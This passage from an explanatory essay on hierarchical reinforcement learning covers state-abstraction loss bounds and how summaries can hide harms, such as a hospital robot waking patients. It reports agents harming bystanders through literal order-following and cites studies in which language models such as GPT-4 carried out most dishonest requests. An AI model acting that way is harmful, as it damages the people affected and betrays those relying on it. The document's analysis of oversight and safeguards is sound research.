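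Other theorems let merged states differ slightly and bound the resulting loss in value. They have the form *V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ L* for every starting state *s*, where *V\** is the value under the best policy and π is the policy the agent gets by planning with its summary. The true loss may be far below *L*. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, no policy's value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so a bound above that figure is uninformative.

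### Merging states that are nearly alike

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* analyses four rules for merging states. The first merges states if their Q-values under the best policy are within ε of each other for every action. The second compares rewards and the probabilities of reaching each abstract state. The other two convert each state's Q-values into shares and compare those. One makes the shares proportional to the Q-values, and the other makes them proportional to *e* raised to each Q-value. Two states can have matching shares even if one is worth more, but the theorems for these two rules also limit how far the totals used to calculate the shares may differ.

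For the first rule, the bound is

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof shows where each part comes from:

1. The manager's Q-values average over the merged states, so each average can be off by ε. These errors add up over later steps to at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The manager may overrate one action by that much and underrate a better one by as much, so a single bad choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
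3. It may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted total of those losses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, from 200ε to 20,000ε, while the maximum possible return grows only tenfold, from 10 to 100. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

If the parcel robot's designer merges two positions that are one step apart, ε is about 0.0086 and the bound is 172, even though the robot can never earn more than 1. The summary may still be good, because the robot may need to do the same thing in both positions.

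The researchers solved each problem with γ = 0.95, then merged states whose Q-values were within ε of each other. In a small taxi problem, little changed until ε reached 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, the number of states fell without lowering the policy's value, but beyond 0.025 the value dropped sharply. (For this γ, the bound also happens to become uninformative at 0.025.) The researchers attribute the sudden drop to the task, because the taxi gets no reward once the summary lacks a fact it needs to finish the job. On the random problem, value declined smoothly as ε grew, because many nearly optimal policies were still available.

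The second rule doesn't require Q-values, which are unknown until the problem is solved, but its bound is much weaker. The bound has (1 − γ)³ in its denominator and grows with the number of ground states. For 100 ground states and γ = 0.95, it is about 1.5 million times ε. *Lost in abstraction* (Starre, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives a bound for the same rule that depends on the number of abstract states instead. If the 100 states reduce to 10, this bound is about 7,600 times ε, which is informative only when ε is below about 0.003.

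### Options that stop where the summary changes

In all these results, the agent takes the same action in all the states it merges together. A worker that sees the full state can do better, because it can turn left on one side of a room and right on the other while following the same order. Abel and colleagues study this arrangement using φ-relative options. Such an option may start anywhere in one abstract state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. While the option runs, its policy may depend on the ground state. In their four-room world, φ maps each state to its room, so each option covers one room.

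Once the manager has chosen one option for each room, each ground state has exactly one rule for what to do there. With ordinary options, the same ground state can have several values, depending on which option is still running. The restriction lets Abel and colleagues define the loss of a summary and its options as how far the best policy the manager can express falls short of the optimal policy, measured from the starting state where the gap is largest.

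They prove four conditions, each of which is enough to keep the loss small. In the table, the "ideal option" follows the best policy for the whole problem until the agent leaves the abstract state. *N* is the number of ground states, and *R* is the largest possible reward.

| Condition | Loss is at most |
|---|---|
| Each abstract state has an option that earns within ε of the ideal option from every ground state, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | ε / (1 − γ) |
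| Each abstract state has an option whose expected reward is within ε₁ of the ideal option's, and whose discounted probabilities of ending in each state are within ε₂ | (ε₁ + *N*ε₂*R*) / (1 − γ)² |
| Each abstract state has an option whose probability of ending in any given state after any given number of steps is within τ of the ideal option's (only for tasks with a goal to reach) | τγ*N* / (1 − γ)² |
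| For every policy the manager can express, rewards are within ε₁ of those in the manager's model, and transition probabilities differ by at most ε₂ in total | (2ε₁ + γ*R*ε₂ / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) |

They also prove that the loss can be at most η only if every abstract state has an option within η of the ideal one. Together with the first row of the table, this bounds the loss from both sides. With γ = 0.99, if every room has an option within 0.001 of ideal, the manager can express a policy that loses at most 0.1. If any room lacks such an option, every policy the manager can express loses more than 0.001 from some starting state.

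None of the four bounds contains a term for the loss caused by φ. Even a φ that merges every state loses nothing if one option follows the best policy everywhere, because the worker then makes all the decisions. The options must contain the information the manager lacks. In the room with two doors and a hidden wall, a good option would go to the desk from the east half and back to the lobby from the west half. A worker can learn that option only if it has information about where the wall is and what the trip is for, so the designer would have to give up some downward hiding to get upward hiding. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that ideal options are hard to obtain.

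The four-room experiment gave a learning agent options that met the first condition. With one option per room, the agent found a nearly optimal policy from very little experience, since it had no choices to make. With more options per room, it did worse for the same amount of experience but approached the best policy as experience grew. With randomly chosen options, it failed even with a million samples, the largest budget. So even when the theorem guarantees that a good policy exists, the number of options affects how quickly an agent finds it.

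For a hierarchy of *n* levels, Abel and colleagues prove that the loss is at most *n*(κ + ℓ). Here κ limits how much a policy's value may change when a level describes it in coarser terms, and ℓ limits how much worse the best policy at one level may be than the best at the level below. This bound grows in proportion to the number of levels, so if κ and ℓ are both 0.01, five levels lose at most 0.1. The loss is measured against the best policy for the whole problem, a stricter standard than recursive optimality. The theorem assumes that κ and ℓ stay small at every level. Abel and colleagues strongly suspect that this holds for well-chosen abstractions, but they don't prove it.

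### Predictions that some option can match

A manager that plans needs a model of what its instructions will do, and most earlier theory on combined state and action abstractions did not define one. Cipollone and colleagues start from such a model and give a test for when its predictions can be trusted. They call a model that passes this test a Realizable Abstraction.

For each order in each abstract state, the model predicts the reward that the agent will collect before leaving and a discounted arrival probability for each neighbouring abstract state. The discounted arrival probability is the probability that the agent goes there next, multiplied by γ for each step it takes to arrive. With γ = 0.95, a certain arrival counts as 0.57 if it takes 11 steps and 0.34 if it takes 21.

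The model may predict only what some option can achieve, within a tolerance, from every entry state. An entry state is a ground state in which the agent can arrive from the previous abstract state. For each order there must be a φ-relative option *o* such that, for every entry state *s* and every neighbour *z*,

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\tilde V - V^o(s)\big) \le \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\gamma)\big(\tilde p(z) - p^o(z \mid s)\big) \le \beta$$

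Here *Ṽ* and *p̃* are the model's predictions of reward and arrival, *Vᵒ* and *pᵒ* are what the option achieves, and α and β are the tolerances. Requiring the tolerances to hold at every entry state rules out the mistake in the two-door room, where the manager's estimate of 0.9 was correct on average over entries but badly wrong for the west door.

Cipollone and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a region that has two entries from the same neighbour, one 11 steps from the exit and the other 21. If the model predicts 0.6, it is nearly right for the first entry and far too high for the second. The model's predictions can depend on the previous abstract state, so it could store 0.57 for the first entry and 0.34 for the second if they led in from different neighbours. Here both lead in from the same one, so the model has to use a single value for both.

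Both inequalities only prevent the model from overestimating by more than the tolerances, so a model that predicted no reward and no movement would satisfy them. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the model to be admissible, meaning that for every option, some order has predictions at least as high as what the option achieves from any entry state.

### Two cases and the effect of a long horizon

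If the model meets both requirements, the agent can take the best plan in the model, carry it out with the matching options, and lose at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\alpha + \frac{\beta\bar S}{1-\bar\gamma}\right)$$

S̄ is the number of abstract states, and γ is the discount factor for each of the worker's single steps and γ̄ for each step in the manager's model. The number of ground states doesn't appear and may be infinite. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most any policy can earn is again 1/(1 − γ).

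Suppose γ = 0.9, γ̄ = 0.5, α = 0.001, β = 0.0001 and S̄ = 3. The bracket is 0.001 + 0.0003 / 0.5 = 0.0016, and dividing it by (1 − γ)² = 0.01 gives a loss of at most 0.16 out of a possible 10.

Now suppose γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.8, α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and S̄ = 10. The bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.06, and (1 − γ)² is 0.0025. The bound is therefore 24, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 20, so it guarantees nothing even though α and β look small.

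They look small partly because the definition multiplies the errors by 1 − γ. Let *a* = α/(1 − γ) be the actual error in predicted reward and *b* = β/(1 − γ) the actual error in an arrival probability. As a share of the most that any policy can earn, the bound is then

$$a + \frac{b\,\bar S}{1-\bar\gamma}$$

In the first case this is 0.01 + 0.001 × 3 / 0.5 = 0.016. In the second it is 0.2 + 0.02 × 10 / 0.2 = 1.2. The factor 1/(1 − γ̄) is roughly the number of future orders that matter to the manager, two in the first case and five in the second. An error in predicting where one order leads affects every order after it, so it has a larger effect when more orders follow. A manager with a long task therefore needs either more accurate predictions or fewer, longer orders.

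The bound in the second case is also somewhat too high, because the formula counts all ten abstract states as possible destinations. If each room has three neighbours, and the model correctly assigns zero probability to moving directly to any other room, only those three can contribute errors. The bound then falls to 10, half of the maximum.

Using longer orders to lower γ̄ has limits too. Cipollone and colleagues prove that γ̄ can be below γ only if the agent spends many steps in each abstract state and rewards are infrequent. If any option can leave some abstract state in one step, γ̄ must equal γ. This is a severe restriction for ordinary rooms, because a robot that has just come through a doorway can usually go back in one step. With γ̄ equal to γ, the bound rises from 0.16 to 0.4 in the first case and from 24 to 84 in the second.

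In the region with two entries, an admissible model must predict at least 0.57, which overstates the slower trip by 0.23. With three abstract states and γ̄ = 0.8, this error alone makes the bound more than three times what any policy could earn. A single option can take the shortest path from both entries, but the bound is still large because the manager mispredicts the slower trip.

Looser proofs explain only part of the trouble with long tasks. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study tasks that last a fixed number of steps, *H*, with single-step actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They show that treating merged states as one can cost, per attempt at the task, at most

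$$H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P$$

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states and η_P is the largest total difference in their probabilities of reaching each abstract state. The *H²* arises because the agent may go astray at each of *H* steps and may lose up to *H* in reward each time. If η_R is 0 and η_P is 0.01, the limit is 2 out of a possible 20 for a task of 20 steps, and 50 out of a possible 100 for a task of 100 steps.

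Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that this limit is tight up to a constant factor, so in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the length. Agents that explore by assuming the best about what they haven't tried incur it as an additional loss on every attempt, and in the worst case no agent that sees only the summary can avoid it. The loss is much smaller in many particular problems, as in the example of the parcel robot's hidden door, but a designer has to use facts about the problem to prove it.

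### Training the options and correcting the model

The definition of a Realizable Abstraction also specifies what each worker should learn. For a given order, the worker maximises the reward it collects before leaving the region, while keeping the discounted probability of arriving in each neighbour at or above the model's prediction minus the tolerance. This is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard problem for which learning algorithms exist. For example, a worker with the order "go from the post room to the kitchen" could collect extra reward in the post room only if it still reached the kitchen often enough and soon enough. Under strict reward hiding, it would be rewarded only for reaching the kitchen.

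Cipollone and colleagues build an algorithm, RARL, on this idea. The designer supplies φ and the manager's model. RARL plans with the model and follows the plan. When it needs an option it doesn't have yet, it hands control of that region to a learning algorithm for constrained problems, which trains there until it has a good enough option. RARL then compares the reward the option earns with the model's prediction. If the prediction was too high by more than a set margin, RARL lowers the prediction and plans again.

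Overestimated rewards are useful at first because they lead the agent to regions it hasn't tried. Once it has trained an option there, the correction removes the overestimate. RARL trains an option at most once for each combination of previous state, present state and order, so the total experience it needs is proportional to the number of combinations it has to train.

RARL can correct only rewards. It can't change φ, and the model's predictions about where orders lead must be accurate from the start. If φ treats the two halves of the room with the hidden wall as one state, RARL won't separate them, however long it trains.

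To make training practical, RARL trains its workers on whichever entry states the agent currently uses, so an option only has to match the predictions on average over those entries. If the manager's plan changes, the entries may change too. Cipollone and colleagues also assume that old options remain good enough when this happens, and call the matter marginal. But in the two-door room, a worker that usually enters by the east door could meet its target on average, then fail on every trip once the manager switched doors. Training for every entry state, as the original definition requires, would avoid this. Cipollone and colleagues prove their results but report no experiments with RARL.

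### Learning a model from summaries

A manager that isn't given a model has to estimate one by counting what followed each action. Standard proofs that such estimates become accurate rely on concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that an average from *n* samples is far from the true mean. The usual versions assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution.

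Samples from a Markov decision process aren't fully independent even when the agent sees the full state. Earlier researchers showed that the usual inequality still holds in that case, because every sample from a given state and action has the same distribution, whatever came before. Starre shows that this argument fails when the agent sees only abstract states.

His counterexample has four ground states and one action. Abstract state A contains states 1 and 2, and abstract states B and C contain one ground state each. From state 1 the agent goes to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2 these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. The agent starts in state 1.

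The probability that the agent's first move from A leads to B is 0.6. For the second move, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the moves were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B puts the agent back in state 1, where B again has probability 0.6. An agent that sees only "A" can't tell that its two samples are linked.

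Abstraction can produce samples that are both dependent and drawn from different distributions. Starre proves that the usual inequality still holds for independent samples from different distributions, and the earlier argument covers dependent samples from the same distribution, but neither result covers both problems at once.

The repair uses martingales, which are sequences whose next change averages zero given everything that has happened so far. Each time the agent leaves A, there is a true probability of reaching B from the ground state it was actually in. The difference between the outcome and that probability averages zero, whatever happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a sum of such differences can drift, and it doesn't require independence. Starre uses it to prove that the total error in the estimated probabilities for one abstract state and action exceeds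 ε with probability at most

$$2^{\bar S} e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$$

where *n* is the number of samples. The version for independent samples has a 2 in place of the 8, so the repair requires roughly four times as much experience. With three abstract states, an agent that wants an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence needs about 4,060 samples instead of 960. The result also appears in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022).

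This guarantee is limited because the counts approach an average that shifts when the agent's plan changes, as the manager's 0.9 does in the two-door room. To guarantee good behaviour as well as an accurate average, Starre adds the second merging rule, which requires all the ground states in an abstract state to have similar rewards and transitions. The average then stays nearly the same whichever of those ground states the agent visits.

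With that rule, Starre extends a guarantee for R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes the highest possible reward for any action it hasn't tried often enough. The amount of experience required depends on the number of abstract states rather than ground states. However, the agent incurs an extra loss that grows with the differences between merged states and with the square of the planning horizon. Starre also claims that similar results hold for the first merging rule, based on Q-values, but only sketches the proof. Designers with a simulator can instead draw independent samples from it and use the standard inequalities.

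Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, take the options as fixed and ask which summary allows accurate planning with them. They prove that a manager can simulate its options accurately if and only if the summary predicts, as well as the full state does, whether each option can start and where it ends. A summary that omits the wall in the two-door room fails this test for "go to the desk".

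Learning the worker and the manager's model together breaks another assumption, because the probabilities the manager is estimating change as the worker improves. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which the manager can still learn from a limited number of attempts. Roughly, as a worker gets closer to the best score on its own task, the places where it ends up and the reward it collects for the manager must get closer to those of an ideal worker. The total difference in end-point probabilities may be at most twice the worker's shortfall in score.

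In the main example, an agent collects treasure in four rooms on the way to a goal. The worker sees the inside of its room but not which room it is in, while the manager sees everything. All the rooms follow the same rules, so the experience required doesn't grow with the number of rooms. But the conditions fail if a worker told to leave a room has two doors that are equally good for its own task, because the manager then has no single set of probabilities to learn.

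## Harms that a reward-preserving summary can hide

These theorems measure loss only in terms of the reward that the designer wrote down. Even the strictest of Li and colleagues' five kinds of abstraction only requires a summary to keep details that affect the rewards or the probabilities of reaching each abstract state. The summary can omit any other detail, however much it matters to the people nearby.

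Suppose a hospital uses the delivery robot to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a nurses' station. The shortest route takes 15 steps and runs through a ward, where the noise of the wheels wakes patients. A service corridor takes 17 steps and disturbs nobody. A delivery still earns a reward of 1, so the routes are again worth 0.86 and 0.84. Whether the patients are asleep changes neither the reward nor where the robot ends up. A summary that omits whether they are asleep therefore passes the strictest test with a loss of 0, and the plan with the highest value sends the robot through the ward on every trip.

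Dietterich's condition for ignoring variables throughout a task is stricter because it also requires that the task's effect on the ignored variables not depend on the variables it keeps. Ignoring patients' sleep would violate this requirement, since whether they wake up depends on where the robot is. But the condition covers only variables in the designer's model, and a designer who never thought about sleep would have left it out.

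In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) call undesired effects beyond the intended ones "negative side effects". In one of their examples, a self-driving car whose makers have checked that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules may still drive fast through puddles and splash people, because that minimizes travel time and its model leaves out the splashing. They note that side effects are typically hard to identify at design time when they don't stop the agent from finishing its task. A manager that learns only whether a task was completed would also miss them.

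Which details are relevant depends on the quantity the designer wants to preserve. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) keeps a cost function separate from the reward and applies the strictest of the five tests to the cost. If there were a cost for waking patients, this test would make sleep relevant and the address on the medicine irrelevant. The method starts with the variables that directly affect the cost, then adds whatever affects those variables, until there is nothing left to add.

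The agent still chooses actions using the full state, but it uses the small cost model to keep its expected cost within a limit. Simão and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within this limit even while the agent is learning. The proof assumes that someone supplies a correct cost model in advance, so the method can't protect patients from a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Rare harms that disappear into an average

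A summary can hide a harm from the manager even when the reward includes that harm. When a summary merges several ground states, the manager's penalty for the merged state is an average weighted by how often the robot visits each, just as the success rate of 0.9 in the two-door room is an average.

Suppose the service corridor ends in double doors. The way is clear on 99 of every 100 entries. On the other, the robot blocks the doors while a porter is rushing a patient to surgery, for a penalty of 1,000. If the summary leaves out the porter, the manager has only the average penalty for using the doors, which is 10. A detour has a penalty of 15, so the manager always uses the doors. If the summary included the porter, the manager would take the detour only when the porter was there, and the average penalty would be 0.15.

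The exact conditions would rule out this merger because the costs differ so much, and the bounds for approximate mergers would be far too large to guarantee anything. But a designer who looks only at the manager's figure of 10 gets no warning. The record may look even better early on, since there is about a 60% chance that the robot meets no porter in its first 50 trips.

If nobody can see the porter before the robot reaches the doors, 10 is the correct forecast of the penalty, and more information about the state wouldn't change the choice. But expected reward doesn't distinguish between penalties with the same mean. A robot that scuffs the floor on every trip, with a penalty of 10 each time, has the same average as one that delays an operation once in 100 trips, and hospital staff would want to know which robot they had.

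*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) trains options with a measure that distinguishes such cases. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, which in the paper's experiments means the worst 10%. It is 10 for the scuffed floor and 100 for the blocked doors, because the worst tenth of blocked-door trips contains one disaster for every nine harmless trips. The method minimises the average loss while keeping conditional value at risk below a limit.

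Some methods for limiting rare disasters add a number to the agent's state that tracks how much more loss the agent can incur before the attempt counts as one of the bad cases. An agent that only maximises expected reward doesn't need this number. A summary that is good enough for maximising expected reward can therefore omit information the agent needs to limit rare disasters.

The tests used three simulated robots, with 36 training runs per method. Properties such as body mass and ground friction varied between trials. The options did better in the worst tenth of cases than options trained only on average loss, and better on average than options trained only for bad cases. On one robot, the agent learned one option for running and another for steadying its body, which it used mainly in rare conditions. All the agents chose options using the full state, so these results come from a change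 of objective and don't measure the effect of hiding state.

A stricter approach avoids averaging harm. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) requires every unsafe state the agent has explored to belong to an abstract state labelled unsafe, even if that means labelling some safe states unsafe too. After one encounter with the porter, the abstract state "at the double doors" would count as unsafe, and the robot would have to take the detour every time unless the designer split that state. Worst-case planning in parti-game has the same drawback. The rule also doesn't cover dangers the agent hasn't yet encountered.

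### Workers that follow orders to the letter

As with the collisions in the office corridor, a penalty that reaches only the manager doesn't restrain the worker. Suppose the hospital penalises the manager for waking patients, and the manager orders the worker to reach the far door of the service corridor. Under strict reward hiding, the worker doesn't receive the penalty, so it saves three steps by cutting through a side room where two patients are asleep.

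The manager learns that the worker completed the task quickly and that the trip incurred a penalty. It can stop giving that order, but it has no order for making the same trip without waking anyone. The outcome may still be recursively optimal. A better summary would help only if the manager also had a better order to give.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of practical research problems, raises the concern in a footnote that sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve people's. In a related failure, a team of language models loses an ethical constraint as one agent passes a task to another.

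### What better information would change

The best reply is that the reward is at fault, not the hiding, and that the hospital should fix the reward. If the hospital gave the manager a sensor on every bed but kept the same reward, the manager would still choose 0.86 over 0.84 and send the robot through the ward.

For the original ward example, the reply is correct about the manager's choice. If sleep has no effect on the reward, knowing who is asleep can't improve the plan by the manager's own standard. But the reply also depends on somebody noticing the harm and on a corrected reward then fixing it, and hiding who is asleep can prevent both.

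*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) shows how a person can notice a harm that the agent's model does not represent. In its example, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The robot and the user both have a map of the room, and the robot gives the user sample runs from start to goal. The user sees that the path crosses the rug and moves it, so the robot does not have to learn that dirtying the rug is harmful. The user then asks for new sample runs to check that the robot can still do its job. In two simulated settings, this approach reduced side effects without stopping the agent from completing its task.

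Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method depends on the user seeing the path. A user told only that the box arrived after 15 steps, which is roughly what a feudal manager is told, would have no reason to think about the rug. Similarly, a night nurse at the hospital who reads only the manager's log sees just a list of prompt deliveries. Sample runs are also incomplete, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that the user's estimate of the harm becomes more accurate with more, and more varied, runs. They also restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

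A poor summary can keep a correction to the reward from working. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein warn that when the state contains only the features needed for the task, a harm may not have the Markov property, which makes it harder for the agent to learn from feedback to avoid it. For example, suppose patients are asleep on half of the robot's trips, and the hospital subtracts 0.03 from the value of any trip that wakes them. The ward route is then worth 0.83 when they are asleep and 0.86 when they are awake, while the corridor is worth 0.84. If the manager's summary records whether patients are asleep, the manager takes the corridor when they are. If it doesn't, the ward route's average value of 0.845 still beats the corridor, so the manager keeps sending the robot through the ward and waking them.

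The uninformed manager earns only about 0.006 less reward than the informed one. A designer willing to lose 0.01 would accept this summary as near-optimal, even though the robot wakes the ward on half its trips. The hospital could raise the penalty until the manager always avoided the ward, but the robot would then take the long way round even when everyone was awake.

Access to the full state doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what is dangerous. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) concludes from experiments in a small test world, Island Navigation, that agents can't learn good representations of safety from reward signals alone.

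Hiding information also matters when the manager has values beyond its reward. A simple Q-learning manager has none, so facts about sleeping patients wouldn't affect its choices. But a night nurse who dispatches the robot and learns that the short route wakes six people can choose the corridor instead, without anyone changing the reward. A summary that omits the effect on patients' sleep takes that opportunity away from the nurse, so it isn't harmless even if it loses no reward.

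### People who set only a goal

People don't always apply their values when they delegate. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies on this with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the design and results.

The main task was to observe the roll of a die and report the number. Participants earned more for higher numbers, so they had a reason to lie. Some reported the number themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine. One group of delegators specified what the machine should report for each possible roll. Another chose whether to train the machine on data from an honest player, one who cheated occasionally, or one who always reported a six. A third only set the machine's goal, on a seven-point scale from "maximize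 accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the participant handled the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the roll in person | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | About half |
| Set a goal for the machine | 12–16% |

The person here is the manager and the machine is the worker. Unlike the hospital's manager, the participants had the facts they needed, since they could guess what a machine would do if told to maximise profit. The experiments varied how much of the cheating they had to spell out, so the results are evidence about vague orders more than about hidden state. They suggest that a manager's good intentions offer less protection when its orders are coarse, even if it could work out what the worker will do.

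Another safeguard would be a worker that refuses bad orders. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for people and language models to carry out. In the die task, human agents complied with 42% of fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 with 93%. In a game about reporting income for tax, humans complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. The most effective countermeasure was a user message that explicitly forbade cheating in that task, while general appeals to ethics did less. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3. All these models are much older than those in use in late 2026, so the compliance rates may no longer hold.

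### Hierarchy as an aid to supervision

Some researchers have hoped that hierarchy would make oversight easier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an office-cleaning robot whose user could judge its work properly by inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Those signals may not reflect a side effect that the user would penalise after a thorough inspection.

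The paper suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning as one way to train agents when careful human judgement is scarce. The top-level agent makes few decisions, so it may be able to learn from infrequent rewards, while the system gives its sub-agents frequent artificial rewards for completing their tasks. A person would then need to judge only the top level's results. This relies on the artificial rewards being right, so the footnote about sub-agents with the wrong goals applies here.

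In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) analyse a case where people can give reliable feedback only on short pieces of work. In their running example, a model writes a long essay. The manager chooses the arguments and the worker writes each one out. An essay with 20 arguments of 100 words each has 2,000 words, but they assume that a person can reliably judge at most 100 words at a time.

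The analysis also assumes that the designer supplies a goal function, which specifies the exact state the worker should reach for each of the manager's orders, and that some policy can reach each goal with certainty. The worker's reward is the person's ratings for the piece plus a large bonus for ending in the goal state. If each word can earn a rating between 0 and 1, the bonus in this example is at least 4,000, and the ratings total at most 100. A worker that is still learning would therefore accept the worst possible ratings if this raised its chance of reaching the goal by more than 2.5 percentage points. Once it can reach the goal reliably, the ratings determine how it gets there.

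With numerical ratings, feedback on the short pieces is enough. Yan and Lipton prove that the shortfalls from the individual pieces add up instead of multiplying. If the workers use a standard learning method, the average shortfall per essay shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of essays, so quadrupling the number of essays roughly halves it.

Comparisons are less informative than ratings. Saying which of two versions of an argument is better does not show whether the argument belongs in the essay at all, so a person may also have to compare outlines. The person can judge an outline by how well the current workers would carry it out, but keeping track of the workers' abilities is demanding. Imagining that every argument will be written perfectly is easier, but it biases the judgements while the workers are imperfect. Halving the part of the error that comes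 from low-level comparisons takes about 4 times as many of them if outlines are judged by the workers' current abilities, and 16 times as many if perfect writing is assumed.

The result supports part of the hope, because nobody has to judge a whole essay at once. But in the version with numerical ratings, a person rates every piece of every training essay, so the total amount of reading doesn't fall. The scheme also relies on people looking at what the worker produced, so it doesn't show that they could supervise by reading only the manager's summary. And since the total score is a sum of ratings, it omits any harm that nobody can recognise in a single piece. Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the learned policy is only as good as the goal function.

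### A cost limit for the manager

Once someone has named a harm and given it a cost, the designer has to decide which level should control it. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) rejected having the manager attach a cost limit to each order, such as "reach the nurses' station and wake at most one patient", for three reasons. The manager would have to choose among endless combinations of goals and limits. A worker rewarded for getting closer to its goal might stop short of it to stay within its limit. An overall limit is also hard to divide among many orders without making some of their limits too strict or too loose.

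Their system, HiLiTE, enforces the limit only at the upper level. Before each order, the manager checks that

$$B(s) + F(s) - c(s) \le C$$

*B(s)* is the expected cost from the start of the task up to and including this order, *F(s)* is the expected cost from this order to the end, *c(s)* is the expected cost of the order itself and *C* is the limit. The formula subtracts *c(s)* because *B(s)* and *F(s)* both include it. For example, if the robot has incurred a cost of 12 and the expected costs are 6 for the next order and 10 for the rest of the trip, the total is 18 + 16 − 6 = 28, which is within a limit of 30.

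The worker is rewarded only for reaching its subgoal and is penalized for the costs it incurs on the way. The penalty departs from strict reward hiding because it gives the worker a reason to avoid the side room with the sleeping patients. In principle, the manager could make its check without seeing every hazard, since it needs only an estimate of cost from the lower level. Dayan and Hinton's exception to information hiding likewise let managers receive the measured cost of each task.

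Pankayaraj and Varakantham tested HiLiTE in small simulated worlds where each pit added 10 penalty points and the total was limited. In a four-room world with a limit of 30, HiLiTE earned about as much reward as a hierarchical agent with no limit, while two leading non-hierarchical methods exceeded the limit. In a grid where the agent had to fetch a key before reaching the goal, those two methods stayed within limits of 60 and 90 but earned much less reward than HiLiTE.

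The limit applies to the expected cost, so it can still allow a rare but severe harm. The double doors, with their 1-in-100 chance of a cost of 1,000, have an expected cost of 10, well under a limit of 30. The check also depends on accurate cost estimates, which are hard to obtain for rare events. The manager in these experiments had access to the full state, so the experiments didn't test how well the method works when a summary hides the pits.

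### A veto where the details are visible

The other option is to enforce the limit at the level that sees the details. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes a controller in which a learned upper-level policy proposes a change to a power grid, such as disconnecting a line. A fixed lower-level program simulates the grid one step ahead. If the change would overload a line, the program blocks it and the controller does nothing at that step.

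Malik tested the controller in simulated runs of up to 200 steps. In the table, a peak load of 1 means the most heavily loaded line is at its limit.

| Grid and controller | Steps survived | Peak load | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with a failed line: one level | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid with a failed line: one level with vetoes | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid with a failed line: two levels with vetoes | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
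| Large grid: one level | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid: vetoes without a hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid: two levels without vetoes | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid: two levels with vetoes | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the large grid, adding vetoes to the two-level controller lowered the peak load from 0.98 to 0.87, which is the best evidence here for checking at the lower level. But the one-level controller without vetoes did about as well, at 0.88. The test with a failed line didn't include a two-level controller without vetoes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the vetoes.

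Malik describes the program as always enforcing safety, but the one-level controller with vetoes reached an average peak line load of 1.14. A veto can block a harmful action, but after a line fails, doing nothing can also be harmful. A check that looks only one step ahead can also miss an overload that takes several steps to develop. The preprint still contains an instruction to replace placeholder figures, which is another reason to treat its numbers with caution. The upper-level policy also received the line loads, so these tests don't cover one that lacks them.

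A veto works for a harm that a rule can detect just before it happens. The hospital could forbid the worker to exceed a certain noise level near an occupied bed at night, and the manager wouldn't need any information about beds. But a rule applied to each step separately can't enforce a limit on a total, such as waking each patient at most once a week, without a running count. The manager would also need to learn when a veto had stopped or delayed a trip, because otherwise it would keep sending the robot the same way.

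## When the summary is learned rather than designed

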